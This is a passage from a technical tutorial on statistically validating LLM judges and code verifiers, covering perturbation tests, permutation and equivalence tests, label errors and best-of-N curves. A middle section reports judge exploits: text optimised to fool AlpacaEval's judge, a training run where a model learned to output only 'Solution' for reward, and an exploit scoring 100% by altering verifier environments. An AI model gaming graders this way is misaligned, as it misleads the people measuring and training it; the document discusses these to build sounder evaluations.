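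Results for blank inputs therefore need to be reported separately. The 80 failures came from two prompts, each repeated 40 times at temperature zero, so they amount to little more than two observations. A team can ignore them if its software rejects empty candidates before grading. Otherwise it has a fault to fix, even if the judge handles ordinary text well.

### Damaged and reworded inputs

A more demanding test is to change the text and score it again. The score should stay the same if the change doesn't affect quality and fall if the change lowers it.

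#### Noise-response calibration

Khomiakov and Frellsen (2026), in *Noise-Response Calibration*, damage inputs by increasing amounts and test whether performance declines. They measure performance several times at each severity, fit the line

performance = β₀ + β₁ × severity + error,

and divide the estimated slope β₁ by its standard error to get a t-statistic. The judge passes if the slope is significantly below zero.

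As published, the protocol needs labels because it measures performance by accuracy or a similar metric. A team without labels could use the average score instead, assuming that the damage lowers quality. Suppose the team tests five levels of damage five times each, and the average score falls by 3 points per level, with a standard error of 1.2. The t-statistic is −2.5, beyond the 5% cutoff of −1.71 for 25 runs, so the grader responds to the damage.

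In the experiments, GPT-5-mini predicted labels for texts and for rows of tables. For text, the noise dropped words, swapped letters and added typing errors, and accuracy fell significantly on all four datasets. For tables, random noise in the numeric columns produced a significant decline on only 49 of 138 classification tasks and 5 of 21 regression tasks. A task counted if either of two types of noise produced a decline significant at the 5% level. If the two tests were independent and the noise had no real effect, about 13 of the 138 classification tasks would still count by chance.

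Khomiakov and Frellsen suggest that the model may rely on shortcuts or memorised associations on the insensitive tasks. The useful information may also have been in columns the noise did not affect. Median accuracy on clean data was lower for insensitive tasks (61.8% against 69.1%), but the 95% interval for the difference runs from −3.6 to 18.6 points, so the evidence that insensitivity identifies bad judges is weak.

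#### Perturbation suites

The Judge Reliability Harness, which Dev and colleagues built at the research organisation RAND, edits answers in ways that should not change a grader's verdict, such as changing their length, paraphrasing them, or adding blank lines, spaces or indentation. It also rewrites answers so that they clearly break the rubric, which should reverse the verdict.

The two kinds of test catch different faults. A grader that gives everything the same score passes every stability test but fails the tests in which the verdict should reverse. The checksum grader, which passed on repeats and duplicates, fails when someone adds a blank line.

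Dev and colleagues tested four judges on four benchmarks and found none that was reliable on all of them. They report that formatting changes often did more harm than paraphrasing. On student essays marked from 1 to 6, the judges gave the expected mark to 60% of paraphrased essays but only 35% to 52.5% of reformatted ones, depending on the change. However, the score was only 37.5% on the test that repeated unchanged essays, so ordinary variation between calls could explain much of the apparent effect of formatting. Most tests also used only about ten items, which leaves wide uncertainty, since 5 passes out of 10 has a 95% interval from 19% to 81%.

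Damaged inputs can also test graders that are ordinary code. In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) check the official verifiers of software benchmarks with an empty patch and with the reference patch minus one of its added lines. For tasks in a command-line environment, they use runs that do nothing, runs that stop early and runs with one corrupted output file. A person reviews every case in which the verdict differs from the intended one. This review matters because removing a line does not always break a program.

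#### The choice of damage

A judge may detect crude damage but miss the errors that real candidates contain. Weng and Huang (2026), in *When Video Verifier Scores Mislead*, tested models that check descriptions of a video, such as where an object goes as someone shuffles three cups. In the six combinations of model and task that met their criteria, the correct description outscored one with a visibly wrong start 85% to 96% of the time. When the wrong description had errors only between the start and the end, the rate was 46% to 58%, close to chance.

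These rates come from reading a score directly. In a related test, three of four models did far better after writing out their reasoning, so the failure is due to the scoring method as much as to the model. The kind of damage also affected which verifier looked best. Choosing a verifier by its accuracy on statements that denied an event in the video lost 8.9 percentage points of accuracy on statements that kept the event but changed a detail. Generators mostly make this second kind of error.

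### Answers with no content

The most extreme way to damage an input is to remove the answer. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) tested "null models", which return the same text for every prompt, on AlpacaEval 2.0. In this benchmark, a judge (a version of GPT-4 at the time) compares a model's answers with those of a reference model. Constant texts that contained only self-praise won less than 1% of comparisons. A text designed to make the judge misread the comparison template won 86.5% after the benchmark's adjustment for length, compared with 57.5% for the best verified model on the leaderboard.

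The judge rejected the plain constant answers but was fooled by text that someone had optimised for that purpose. This is better evidence of a security flaw than of noise.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) later found, in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, that much simpler inputs can fool judges that compare an answer with a stored correct one. During a training run, their model stopped solving problems and produced only short openings such as "Solution", which the judge kept rewarding. They then tested ten answers with no content, including a blank space and single punctuation marks. On a dataset of questions from many subjects, Qwen2.5-72B accepted them 51.4% of the time on average and GPT-4o 10.4%, while OpenAI's o1 and Claude 4 accepted under 1%. On another dataset, o1 still accepted one opening phrase in 10.8% of cases.

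Training can reduce the problem. On that other dataset, a judge with 7 billion parameters accepted the same phrase 10.9% of the time, compared with 2.0% for a version also trained on 20,000 opening sentences marked as wrong.

Code-based verifiers have similar flaws. Zhang and colleagues cite an exploit that solved no tasks but scored 100% on three agent benchmarks, because the verifiers ran their tests in an environment that the agent or its patch could alter.

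How much such a failure matters depends on how the scores are used. An ordinary model rarely produces a blank answer, so the effect on best-of-N selection may be small. Reinforcement learning makes rewarded outputs more common, so outputs that exploit the flaw can come to dominate even if they are rare at the start.

### Passing without information

Four simple graders show that these checks can miss a serious flaw. None of the four graders can distinguish a correct answer from an incorrect one when both are well spelled.

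| Grader | Repeats | Duplicates | Blank line added | Typing errors added | Meaning reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New random number on each call | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Same score for everything | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Checksum | Passes | Passes | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Fewest spelling errors | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails |

Checks that use only texts and scores cannot establish that a grader is informative. If we randomly reassigned the quality values among a prompt's candidates, reliability, the effect of swapping the order and the verdicts on duplicates would all stay the same, but any link between score and quality would disappear.

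This argument applies only partly to damage tests, because the tester knows which version of an answer is worse. If a grader passes, its scores contain information about quality in a mixture of intact and damaged answers, but they may contain none about the undamaged candidates in a best-of-N pool. A failure can still be enough to rule out a grader for a particular use, as when a judge that accepts blank answers supplies the reward for training. Even if a grader passes every check relevant to its use, quality labels are still needed to establish that its scores track quality.

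## Tests against known quality

Once a team has quality labels, from experts or from a stored list of answers, it can compare the scores of correct and incorrect candidates. The arithmetic is simple, but it is harder to determine how many independent observations the data contain and how far to trust the labels.

### Comparing pass rates

Suppose a team has 1,000 independent labelled candidates, of which 400 are correct. A pass/fail grader passes 240 of the correct ones and 300 of the 600 incorrect ones, so the pass rates are 0.6 and 0.5, and J = 0.1.

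Each pass rate is a proportion, and its variance is the rate times one minus the rate, divided by the number of candidates. The variances of two independent proportions add up, so the standard error of J is

√(0.6 × 0.4/400 + 0.5 × 0.5/600) = 0.032.

Dividing J by its standard error gives z = 3.1. If J were zero, a value at least this far from zero would occur in about 2 of every 1,000 experiments, so the team can reject the hypothesis that the verdicts are unrelated to correctness. The 95% interval for J runs from 0.04 to 0.16. The grader is still weak. Of the candidates it passes, 44% are correct, compared with 40% of all candidates.

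Taking one candidate from each of 1,000 prompts would make the observations independent, but a grader could reach J = 0.1 just by passing more answers to easy prompts. To measure the within-prompt signal that best-of-N selection uses, the team needs several candidates per prompt, and these are not independent because they resemble one another.

### Comparing ranks

The usual choice for a grader with many score levels is the Mann–Whitney test, which tests the AUC. *Powerful statistical inference for nested data using sufficient summary statistics* (Dowding and Haufe, 2017) sets out the steps. For example, one prompt might have four correct candidates, scored 91, 84, 77 and 60, and four incorrect ones, scored 80, 66, 52 and 45.

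1. Rank all eight from the lowest score (1) to the highest (8). The correct candidates have ranks 8, 7, 5 and 3, which add up to 23.
2. Subtract the smallest total that four ranks can have, 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10. The result, U = 13, is the number of pairs in which the correct candidate outscores the incorrect one.
3. Divide by the number of pairs, 4 × 4 = 16, to get an AUC of 0.81.

If scores are unrelated to correctness, the AUC for n₁ correct and n₀ incorrect candidates has mean 0.5 and variance (n₁ + n₀ + 1)/(12 × n₁ × n₀). Here the variance is 0.047 and the standard deviation is 0.22, so an AUC of 0.81 is only 1.4 standard deviations above chance. With so few candidates, we can also compute the p-value exactly. Of the 70 ways to assign four of the eight ranks to the correct candidates, 7 give a U of 13 or more, so the one-sided p-value is 0.10.

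The variance formula assumes that there are no ties and that correct and incorrect candidates have the same distribution of scores. The second assumption is stronger than assuming an AUC of 0.5. Suppose 900 of 1,000 candidates are correct and get middling scores, while each of the 100 incorrect ones is equally likely to score above or below them all. The AUC is 0.5, yet a 5% Mann–Whitney test rejects the hypothesis of equal distributions in about 23% of such experiments. That rejection is correct because the scores do depend on quality, but a team would be wrong to report that correct candidates tend to score higher. *Evaluating Fairness Using Permutation Tests* (2020) shows that a permutation test of the same statistic has this problem too. In large samples, dividing the statistic by a standard error estimated without assuming equal distributions fixes the problem.

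### Shuffling labels within a prompt

The within-prompt permutation test introduced earlier also works with the AUC. The team averages the AUC over every prompt that has both correct and incorrect candidates, then compares this average with the averages it gets after repeatedly shuffling the labels within each prompt. The test works with any other within-prompt statistic, including the gain from best-of-N selection.

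Shuffling labels only within each prompt gives a grader no credit for recognising easy prompts. In the earlier example of two questions with ten responses each and a pooled AUC of 0.9, shuffling all 20 labels together gives a p-value of about 0.0005. Shuffling within each question gives a p-value of 1, because all the scores within a question are tied and the AUC never changes.

### Where shuffling candidates fails

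Shuffling is valid only if the candidates are exchangeable. *Permutation inference for the general linear model* (Winkler, Ridgway and colleagues, 2014) defines this as meaning that rearranging the data does not change their joint distribution. Repeated answers break this condition.

Suppose the eight candidates for each prompt are four copies of one right answer and four copies of one wrong answer, which can easily happen when answers are short. The checksum grader, which scores each distinct text arbitrarily but consistently, gives all the right copies one score and all the wrong copies another. The text with the higher checksum scores higher in all 16 right-wrong pairs, so the AUC for the prompt is either 0 or 1 with equal probability, with a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25.

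Shuffling produces a much narrower spread because the eight labels move separately, so most shuffles leave both "correct" and "incorrect" labels on copies of the same text. If k of the four "correct" labels fall on copies of the higher-scoring text, the AUC is k/4. When the four labels are assigned at random among the eight candidates, the variance of k is 4/7, so the variance of the AUC is (4/7)/16, or 0.036.

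The true variance is therefore seven times what shuffling implies, and the true standard deviation is 2.65 times the shuffled one. Over many prompts, a nominal 5% test rejects whenever the average AUC is more than 1.96 shuffled standard deviations from 0.5. That threshold is only 0.74 true standard deviations, so the test rejects about 46% of the time. Half of these rejections would make the checksum look like an informative grader, and half like a misleading one.

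Adding prompts does not help, because the true and shuffled variances shrink at the same rate. More candidates make the mismatch worse, since with m copies of each answer, the true variance is 2m − 1 times the shuffled one.

| Copies of each answer | Candidates per prompt | True variance ÷ shuffled variance | Rejections by a nominal 5% test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 26% |
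| 4 | 8 | 7 | 46% |
| 8 | 16 | 15 | 61% |
| 32 | 64 | 63 | 80% |

The test's rejection is correct in a sense, because on any one prompt the checksum does separate the right answer from the wrong one, although which of them scores higher is an accident. But the team wants to know whether the grader will favour right answers on new prompts, and shuffling individual candidates does not test that.

*Learning Disease vs Participant Signatures* (Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues, 2017) describes the same problem in medicine. A program that diagnoses Parkinson's disease from repeated records of the same people can do well by recognising the people, if each person's records appear in both the training and the test data. Shuffling the diagnoses record by record does not reveal this, because a program can score better on the real diagnoses than on the shuffled ones by recognising either the disease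 or the people. The paper's remedy is to shuffle the diagnoses person by person, so that all of one person's records get the same diagnosis.

The equivalent for a grader is to shuffle labels text by text, so that all copies of an answer keep the same label. In the example, this gives an AUC of 0 or 1 and the correct variance of 0.25. *Multi-level block permutation* reports that shuffling in blocks controls false positives even when observations depend strongly on one another, though it somewhat reduces statistical power. But the team has to know which answers belong in the same block. A grader may score two solutions with the same mistake alike even when they are worded differently.

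### One statistic per prompt

A safer remedy is to reduce each prompt to a single number and treat prompts rather than candidates as the observations. Any dependence among a prompt's candidates then no longer matters. The team uses each prompt's AUC minus 0.5. If the grader has no tendency to favour right answers, positive and negative values should be equally likely. The team therefore flips the signs at random many times and checks how often the average is at least as far from zero as the actual average.

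Suppose that in the duplicate-answer example the checksum grader, by chance, puts the right answer first on 110 of 200 prompts, for an average AUC of 0.55. Shuffling individual candidates gives a p-value below 0.001, while flipping signs, which is equivalent to tossing one coin per prompt, gives a p-value of 0.18.

Winkler and colleagues state that sign-flipping requires the values to be independent and symmetric about zero, so that a value is as likely to fall a given distance above zero as below it. The checksum grader meets the symmetry condition, since any ranking is as likely as its reverse, but other graders may not. For example, a grader could have an AUC of 0.55 on 90% of prompts and 0.05 on the rest, which averages exactly 0.5. A sample of 20 prompts has a 12% chance of including none of the low-AUC prompts, and then all 20 values are positive and the test rejects. Bootstrapping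 over prompts doesn't need symmetry, but it would fail on the same sample because it cannot resample prompts that the team never drew. Both methods need enough prompts to include the unusual ones. Sign-flipping also can't produce a small p-value from very few prompts. Five prompts allow only 32 sign patterns, so a two-sided p-value cannot fall below 2/32, or 0.06.

Statisticians have also adapted rank tests to grouped data. *Wilcoxon Rank-Based Tests for Clustered Data with R Package clusrank* (2017) reports that two of these tests had false-positive rates close to the nominal 5% in simulations with 20 or 50 groups.

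An average over prompts also needs weights. The AUC of a prompt with one correct and seven incorrect candidates has a variance of 0.107 under the null hypothesis, more than twice that of a prompt with four of each. Dowding and Haufe recommend weighting each group by the inverse of its variance, which gives more power than a plain average. But the weights can change the average if the grader works better on some prompts than on others. *Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney Effects for Clustered Data* (2022) discusses this for dental data, where the number of teeth a patient has may be related to the condition of each tooth. In grading, prompts with an even mix of right and wrong answers get the most weight, and prompts that the model always or never solves drop out, so the weighted average mainly describes prompts of medium difficulty.

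Chacón Sartori and García (2026), in *A Fixed-Budget, Cluster-Aware Standard for LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, show how much the unit of analysis can matter. They used a judge to compare methods of selecting evidence for answers to scientific questions in two fields, each with 200 questions in 10 groups of 20. A binomial test, which treats the questions as independent, made all four main comparisons look significant. A group-level test using all 1,024 possible sign patterns for the 10 groups in each field gave p-values of 0.008, 0.023, 0.039 and 0.059. Only the first is below 0.0125, the threshold they had set in advance to account for running four tests. Three are below the usual 0.05, so the drop from four significant results to one is due partly to the stricter threshold and partly to the grouping.

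### When a grader fails the test

A non-significant result may mean only that the sample was too small, but researchers often read it as proof that there is no effect. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found the words "no effect" in 108 articles in one psychology journal, and almost all of them based that claim on a non-significant result.

An experiment can show that J is too small to matter, though not that it is exactly zero. The team first has to choose the smallest useful J, based on what the grader is for. Suppose, as before, that 40% of candidates are correct and the grader passes 54%. Keeping only the candidates that pass then raises the share of correct answers by 0.4 × 0.6 × J/0.54, or 0.44 × J. If the team needs a gain of at least about 2 percentage points to justify running the grader, the smallest useful J is about 0.05.

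An equivalence test starts from the assumption that J is not close to zero, and the team needs evidence to reject it. The test consists of two one-sided tests, one of the hypothesis that J is 0.05 or more and the other of the hypothesis that J is −0.05 or less. If the team can reject both at the 5% level, it can conclude that J lies between −0.05 and 0.05. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) explains that this is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely within those bounds. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test leaves out 5% at one end.

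Combining this with the ordinary test of J = 0 gives four kinds of result:

| Labelled candidates | Measured J | 95% interval | 90% interval | Conclusion with bounds of ±0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.038 to 0.162 | 0.048 to 0.152 | There is a signal, and it may be useful |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | −0.043 to 0.083 | −0.033 to 0.073 | Undecided |
| 4,000 | 0.01 | −0.022 to 0.042 | −0.016 to 0.036 | Too weak to be useful |
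| 20,000 | 0.02 | 0.006 to 0.034 | 0.008 to 0.032 | There is a signal, but too weak to be useful |

With 1,000 candidates, the 90% interval extends 0.053 on either side of the estimate, so it would not fit inside the equivalence bounds even if the measured J were exactly zero. According to Lakens's sample-size formula, a team needs about 3,500 independent candidates for an 80% chance of establishing equivalence when the true J is zero.

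For a test that uses one AUC per prompt, the corresponding bound is 0.025 on either side of 0.5. By the same calculation, the test needs about 640 prompts if each has four correct and four incorrect candidates with independent scores, and about 3,400 if each has only two distinct answers, each repeated four times. A grader that ranks the best candidates in the middle can also have an AUC this close to 0.5.

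A team that only wants to know whether to drop the grader can skip the lower bound and test whether J is below 0.05. The lower bound distinguishes a useless grader from a misleading one. Using one bound instead of two can change the verdict. *AltRA-Test* (2026) reports simulations of a related problem, comparing a judge with human annotators. A judge better than the humans passed a test for being no worse (one bound) 98.4% of the time, but passed a test for being equivalent (two bounds) only 3.0% of the time.

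The bounds need to be set before anyone sees the data. An alternative is to report the narrowest bounds that the data support, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does for AUCs from more than 11,000 paired trials. For the third row of the table, the narrowest bounds would be ±0.036. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) rightly cautions that such bounds rule out only effects that fall outside them. It treats one of its results, with bounds of ±0.427, as inconclusive.

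Dependence between judges also affects these tests. *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark of how sensitive judges are to prompt wording, tested whether four effects exceeded 0.02, its smallest difference of interest. All four did when the analysis treated every judge as independent, but only two did when it grouped judges from the same vendor.

### Errors in the labels

So far the labels have been correct. Suppose the labeller in the opening example mislabels 10% of the correct candidates and 10% of the incorrect ones, and that these mistakes are unrelated to the grader's verdicts. Of the 420 candidates labelled correct, 360 really are. Of the 580 labelled incorrect, 40 are in fact correct. The difference between the two groups' shares of correct candidates was 1 with perfect labels, and is now 360/420 − 40/580 = 0.79. The measured J is multiplied by this factor, falling from 0.10 to 0.079, and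 so is the distance of an AUC from 0.5.

Independent errors therefore make a real signal harder to detect (the expected z falls from 3.1 to 2.5), but they can't create one, because a true J of zero is still zero after being multiplied by 0.79. They also don't change the ranking of graders, because every grader's J shrinks by the same factor. *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (2019) cites a related result, that training a classifier to maximise AUC on labels with this kind of error leads to the same optimum as training on clean ones. For an equivalence test, a team whose smallest useful J is 0.05 should multiply that bound by 0.79, because a grader with a true J of 0.06 would have a measured J of only about 0.047.

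Errors that the labeller shares with the grader are far more dangerous. Suppose a grader passes every polished answer and fails the rest, and half of the 400 correct candidates and half of the 600 incorrect ones are polished. The grader's true J is zero. Now suppose the labeller's only mistake is to mark one in five of the polished incorrect answers as correct, which produces 60 wrong labels in 1,000. The grader passes 260 of the 460 candidates labelled correct (57%) and 240 of the 540 labelled incorrect (44%), so its measured J is 0.12, with z = 3.8. That is stronger evidence than there was for the informative grader in the opening example.

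This is a particular risk when another language model supplies the labels, since different models make many of the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that nine judges were equivalent to only about two independent ones. One check is to relabel the data with a different model. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) did this for 1,065 test items whose labels came from the same generator as the training labels. The second labeller, from another model family, agreed on 96.5% of them. But if the other 3.5% were all polished wrong answers marked as correct, the useless grader above would have a measured J of 0.07 and a z of 2.2. Relabelling also can't reveal the items that both labellers got wrong.

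Human labels have the same weakness in milder form. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that pass rates measured against imperfect human labels reflect agreement with the annotator rather than with the truth. If we know the annotators' error rates, and their errors are independent of the judge's after accounting for true correctness, we can undo the shrinkage, in the example by dividing 0.079 by 0.79. Without independence, this correction would enlarge a false signal along with a real one.

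Some outputs may have no true label. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025) considers items on which people disagree for good reasons, such as ambiguous rating criteria. When each item was forced to have one label, the judge that agreed with those labels most often sometimes performed as much as 34% worse than the judge chosen by alternative methods.

### Correcting a reported accuracy

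When a team uses a grader to report how accurate a model is, the share of answers that pass is generally not the share that are correct. With pass rates a for correct answers and b for incorrect ones, a model with accuracy θ has an overall pass rate of θa + (1 − θ)b, which equals b + θJ. Solving for θ gives

θ = (overall pass rate − b)/J.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this formula, called the Rogan–Gladen estimator after a 1978 paper on medical screening. The team estimates a and b from a small labelled sample and the overall pass rate from a large unlabelled one. In the opening example, the formula gives (0.54 − 0.5)/0.1 = 0.4, which is the true share.

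*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses the same relationship to test whether a model's failure rate is below a limit. Suppose the limit is 25%, and the judge flags 90% of bad outputs and 20% of good ones, so J = 0.7. The judge would flag 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.25 = 37.5% of outputs from a model exactly at the limit. The test sets its threshold below 37.5% to allow for sampling error in the flagged share and in the judge's two estimated rates. With 10,000 outputs scored by the judge and 100 human-labelled outputs, 25 of them bad, the threshold is 31.2%, which corresponds to a true failure rate of 16%.

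With only the 100 human labels, the test would have allowed an observed failure rate of up to 18%, so the 10,000 extra verdicts make it slightly stricter here but no better. Feng and colleagues derive the condition under which the judge helps. For a model near the limit, with these error rates, J² would have to exceed 0.76, but it is 0.49. In their experiments on toxic comments, hate speech and unsafe answers, the method kept false certifications near the intended 5%, and it did better than human labels alone when the judge was good. They exclude judges with J = 0 from the start.

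The corrected estimate becomes unreliable well before J reaches zero, because dividing by a small number magnifies every error. In the opening example, the estimate of b has a standard error of 0.02. If it came out at 0.52 instead of 0.50, the measured J would be 0.08 and the corrected accuracy would drop from 40% to 25%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) derives a formula for the variance of the corrected estimate, with J² in the denominator. The table applies this formula to a model that is right 40% of the time, with 10,000 answers scored by the grader and 1,000 others labelled. It assumes the grader is equally accurate on correct and incorrect answers.

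| Grader's J | 95% margin of error for the corrected accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | ±2.6 points |
| 0.4 | ±7.5 points |
| 0.1 | ±32 points |
| 0.02 | ±162 points |
| No grader, labels alone | ±3.0 points |

At J = 0.02, the margin is wider than the range from 0% to 100%. Only the best of these graders improves on using the 1,000 labels alone.

The correction is useful when J is high. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied it to a classifier that decided whether two comments on a scientific paper made a similar point. The classifier correctly classified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar pairs in a labelled set, so J was 0.84. The study computed its intervals by resampling whole papers and redrawing both error rates each time, so the intervals include the uncertainty in J.

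*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives an example of low J, in which Mistral Large judged answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to exam questions in several subjects. On biology questions, the judge's J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and 0.09 for Gemma's. The 95% interval for the Gemma value ran from −0.06 to 0.25, so a test at the 5% level would not have distinguished Mistral Large from a judge with no information about Gemma's answers. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's.

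| Method | Estimated lead of Gemma over Qwen | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Correction with one set of error rates for both models | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Correction with separate error rates | −0.2 points | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++ | +14.9 points | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Sharing error rates between the models requires fewer labels, but here the corrected estimate was further from the truth than the estimate from the raw verdicts, and its interval still lay entirely on the wrong side of zero. Estimating the error rates separately for each model removed this false confidence, but the interval was then too wide to be useful.

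PPI++, a form of prediction-powered inference, was the only method in the table to get the direction right. It starts from the accuracy in the labelled sample and adds λ times the difference between the grader's pass rates on the unlabelled and labelled samples. The best weight λ is roughly proportional to J, so a useless grader gets almost no weight and the estimate depends almost entirely on the labels. In Fiedler's biology comparison, PPI++ still overstated Gemma's lead, and its interval missed the true value. Fiedler recommends publishing each model's J, with its confidence interval, next to any corrected accuracy.

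## Varying the number of candidates

A team can also test a grader by using it to choose among candidates. For each prompt, the team keeps the highest-scoring of 2 candidates, then of 4, then of 64, and measures the quality of the ones it keeps. The best-of-N curve, V_N, is the mean quality of the kept candidate as a function of the number of candidates, N. If the scores are pure noise, V_N should not change as N increases.

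### The curve as a weighted average over ranks

The quality-by-rank curve, Q(u), determines the whole best-of-N curve. To see why, follow one of the N candidates for a prompt.

1. Suppose this candidate has rank u. Each of the other N − 1 candidates is an independent draw and ranks lower with probability u, so this candidate wins with probability u^(N−1).
2. If it wins, its expected quality is Q(u). Its rank is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so it contributes ∫ Q(u) u^(N−1) du to the expected quality of the winner.
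3. Each of the N candidates contributes the same amount, so

V_N = ∫₀¹ Q(u) × N u^(N−1) du.

Gui and colleagues call this identity standard and cite earlier work by Khalaf and colleagues. The weight N u^(N−1) is the probability density of the winner's rank. When N = 1, the weight is 1 everywhere, so V_1 is the mean quality, μ. As N grows, the weight shifts towards the top ranks, and at N = 64 the top 1% of ranks has 47% of it.

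The formula uses only the ranks of the scores, so rescaling the scores without changing their order doesn't affect the result. The formula also holds for averages over prompts, with the average Q replacing each prompt's Q. As with averaged correlations, opposite signals on different kinds of prompts can cancel out, so a team with several kinds should plot a separate curve for each.

At N = 2 the weight is 2u, and the formula reduces to

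V_2 − μ = 2 × Cov(u, R).

When answers are either right or wrong and a share p is right, best-of-2 selection raises the expected share of correct answers by 2p(1 − p)(AUC − 0.5) over a random pick. If 30% of answers are correct and the AUC is 0.6, the share rises from 30% to 34.2%. Testing whether best-of-2 beats a random pick is therefore equivalent to testing whether the AUC exceeds 0.5, but this equivalence does not hold for larger N.

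### What noise looks like

If Q is constant, it comes out of the integral. The weights add up to 1, so V_N = μ for every N, even though the winning score still rises with N.

In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, Hou (2026) deliberately produced this pattern. A language model with 1 billion parameters answered 512 school mathematics questions 32 times each, and 20.9% of the answers were correct. Hou then randomly flipped a fixed share of an exact answer checker's verdicts and used the altered verdicts to pick one of the 32 answers to each question.

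| Verdicts flipped | Youden's J | Correct answers, best-of-32 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 77.2% |
| 10% | 0.8 | 53.1% |
| 30% | 0.4 | 28.7% |
| 50% | 0 | 21.1% |

When half the verdicts are flipped, they carry no information, and selection gains 0.2 percentage points, with a margin of error of at most about 3.5 points for 512 questions. The average winning score still rises from 0.5 to 1, because each answer has a 50% chance of passing and at least one of 32 answers is practically certain to pass.

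For a pass/fail grader, the whole curve has a simple formula. If the overall pass rate is π,

V_N = p + (p(1 − p) × J / π) × (1 − (1 − π)^(N−1)).

The middle term is how much the share of correct answers among those that pass exceeds p. The last factor is the chance that at least one of N − 1 candidates passes, which rises from 0 at N = 1 towards 1 as N grows. Li, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Learn from What We HAVE*, derive an equivalent formula for robots that choose among proposed actions. In their example, 90% of proposals are good and the verifier is right 90% of the time, so choosing between two proposals cuts the failure rate from 10% to about 3%.

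The formula applies to one prompt at a time, so using an average across prompts can mislead. If each of Hou's questions had a 20.9% chance of a correct answer, best-of-32 with 10% of verdicts flipped would be right about 70% of the time, not 53%. But the questions differ in difficulty, and for 23% of them none of the 32 answers was correct. The gain contains the factor p(1 − p), so prompts that the model always or never solves add nothing to it. A flat curve may therefore come from prompts whose candidates are all correct or all wrong. If the oracle curve, which shows what perfect selection would achieve, is also flat, we can't learn anything about the grader from the experiment.

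Hou also tried a verifier that checked only the format of an answer. Best-of-32 with this verifier gave 21.3%, and Hou calls it as useless as a coin flip for selecting answers. That is nearly right, though the verifier does provide a little information. With the same model and prompt on the benchmark's test questions, 94.2% of answers had the right format, including practically all the correct ones, so J is about 0.07. The share of correct answers is 19.4% among well-formatted answers and 18.3% among all answers. An experiment with 512 questions can easily miss a gain of 1 point, and the gain would stay that small at any N because nearly every candidate passes.

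### The gain when scores and quality are normal

Suppose that, for a given prompt, quality and score follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ, and quality has standard deviation σ. A candidate whose score is z standard deviations above the mean then has expected quality μ + ρσz. The kept candidate has the highest of N scores, so its expected z is the expected maximum of N standard normal draws, m_N. Hence

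gain = ρ × σ × m_N.

| N | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| m_N | 0.56 | 1.03 | 1.42 | 1.77 | 2.07 | 2.34 |

If essay marks have a standard deviation (σ) of 10 and the grader's correlation with them (ρ) is 0.3, best-of-4 gains about 3.1 marks and best-of-64 about 7.0. Each doubling of N adds less than the one before. A perfect grader gains σ × m_N, where m_N is the expected maximum of N standard normal draws. The imperfect grader gains ρ times as much, so it recovers the same fraction, ρ, of the perfect grader's gain at every N, as in Landesberg's calculation.

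Li and colleagues derive the formula for scores that equal quality plus an independent normal error. In that case, ρ is the quality spread divided by the score spread, or 0.71 when error and quality have the same spread. Their approximation for m_N is meant for large N. It gives 2.40 at N = 64, close to the exact 2.34, but 0.75 at N = 2, where the exact value is 0.56, so exact values are better when there are few candidates.

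The formula also shows how many extra candidates make up for a weak grader. A perfect grader choosing among 4 candidates gains 1.03 standard deviations. A grader with a correlation of 0.5 needs 32 candidates to gain as much.

Real scores may not follow this model, and its predictions get worse as N grows because they depend increasingly on the very top of the score range. For example, in simulations in *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026), a verifier with exploitable flaws had a measured correlation of about 0.50, but at N = 4,096, selection with it achieved only about 0.32 of what selection with a sound verifier would.

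### Estimating the curve from one pool

You can estimate V_N for every N up to the size of a single pool of labelled candidates. Measuring V_16 by repeatedly drawing 16 candidates and keeping the best wastes labels.

1. For each prompt, draw K candidates, score them all and label them all.
2. Sort them from the lowest score (j = 1) to the highest (j = K). Where scores tie, replace each tied candidate's quality with the average for the tied group.
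3. For each N, multiply the quality of the j-th candidate by C(j − 1, N − 1)/C(K, N) and add up the results. Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a.
4. Average over prompts.

The weight in step 3 is the probability that candidate j wins when we pick N of the K at random. Candidate j wins if it is in the subset and the other N − 1 members come from the j − 1 candidates below it. The result is the exact average over all subsets of size N.

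For the earlier prompt, the correct candidates scored 60, 77, 84 and 91, and the incorrect ones scored 45, 52, 66 and 80. Ranked from lowest score to highest, the correct candidates are third, fifth, seventh and eighth.

| N | Subsets | Subsets with a correct winner | V_N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 4 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 28 | 2 + 4 + 6 + 7 = 19 | 0.68 |
| 4 | 70 | 0 + 4 + 20 + 35 = 59 | 0.84 |
| 8 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

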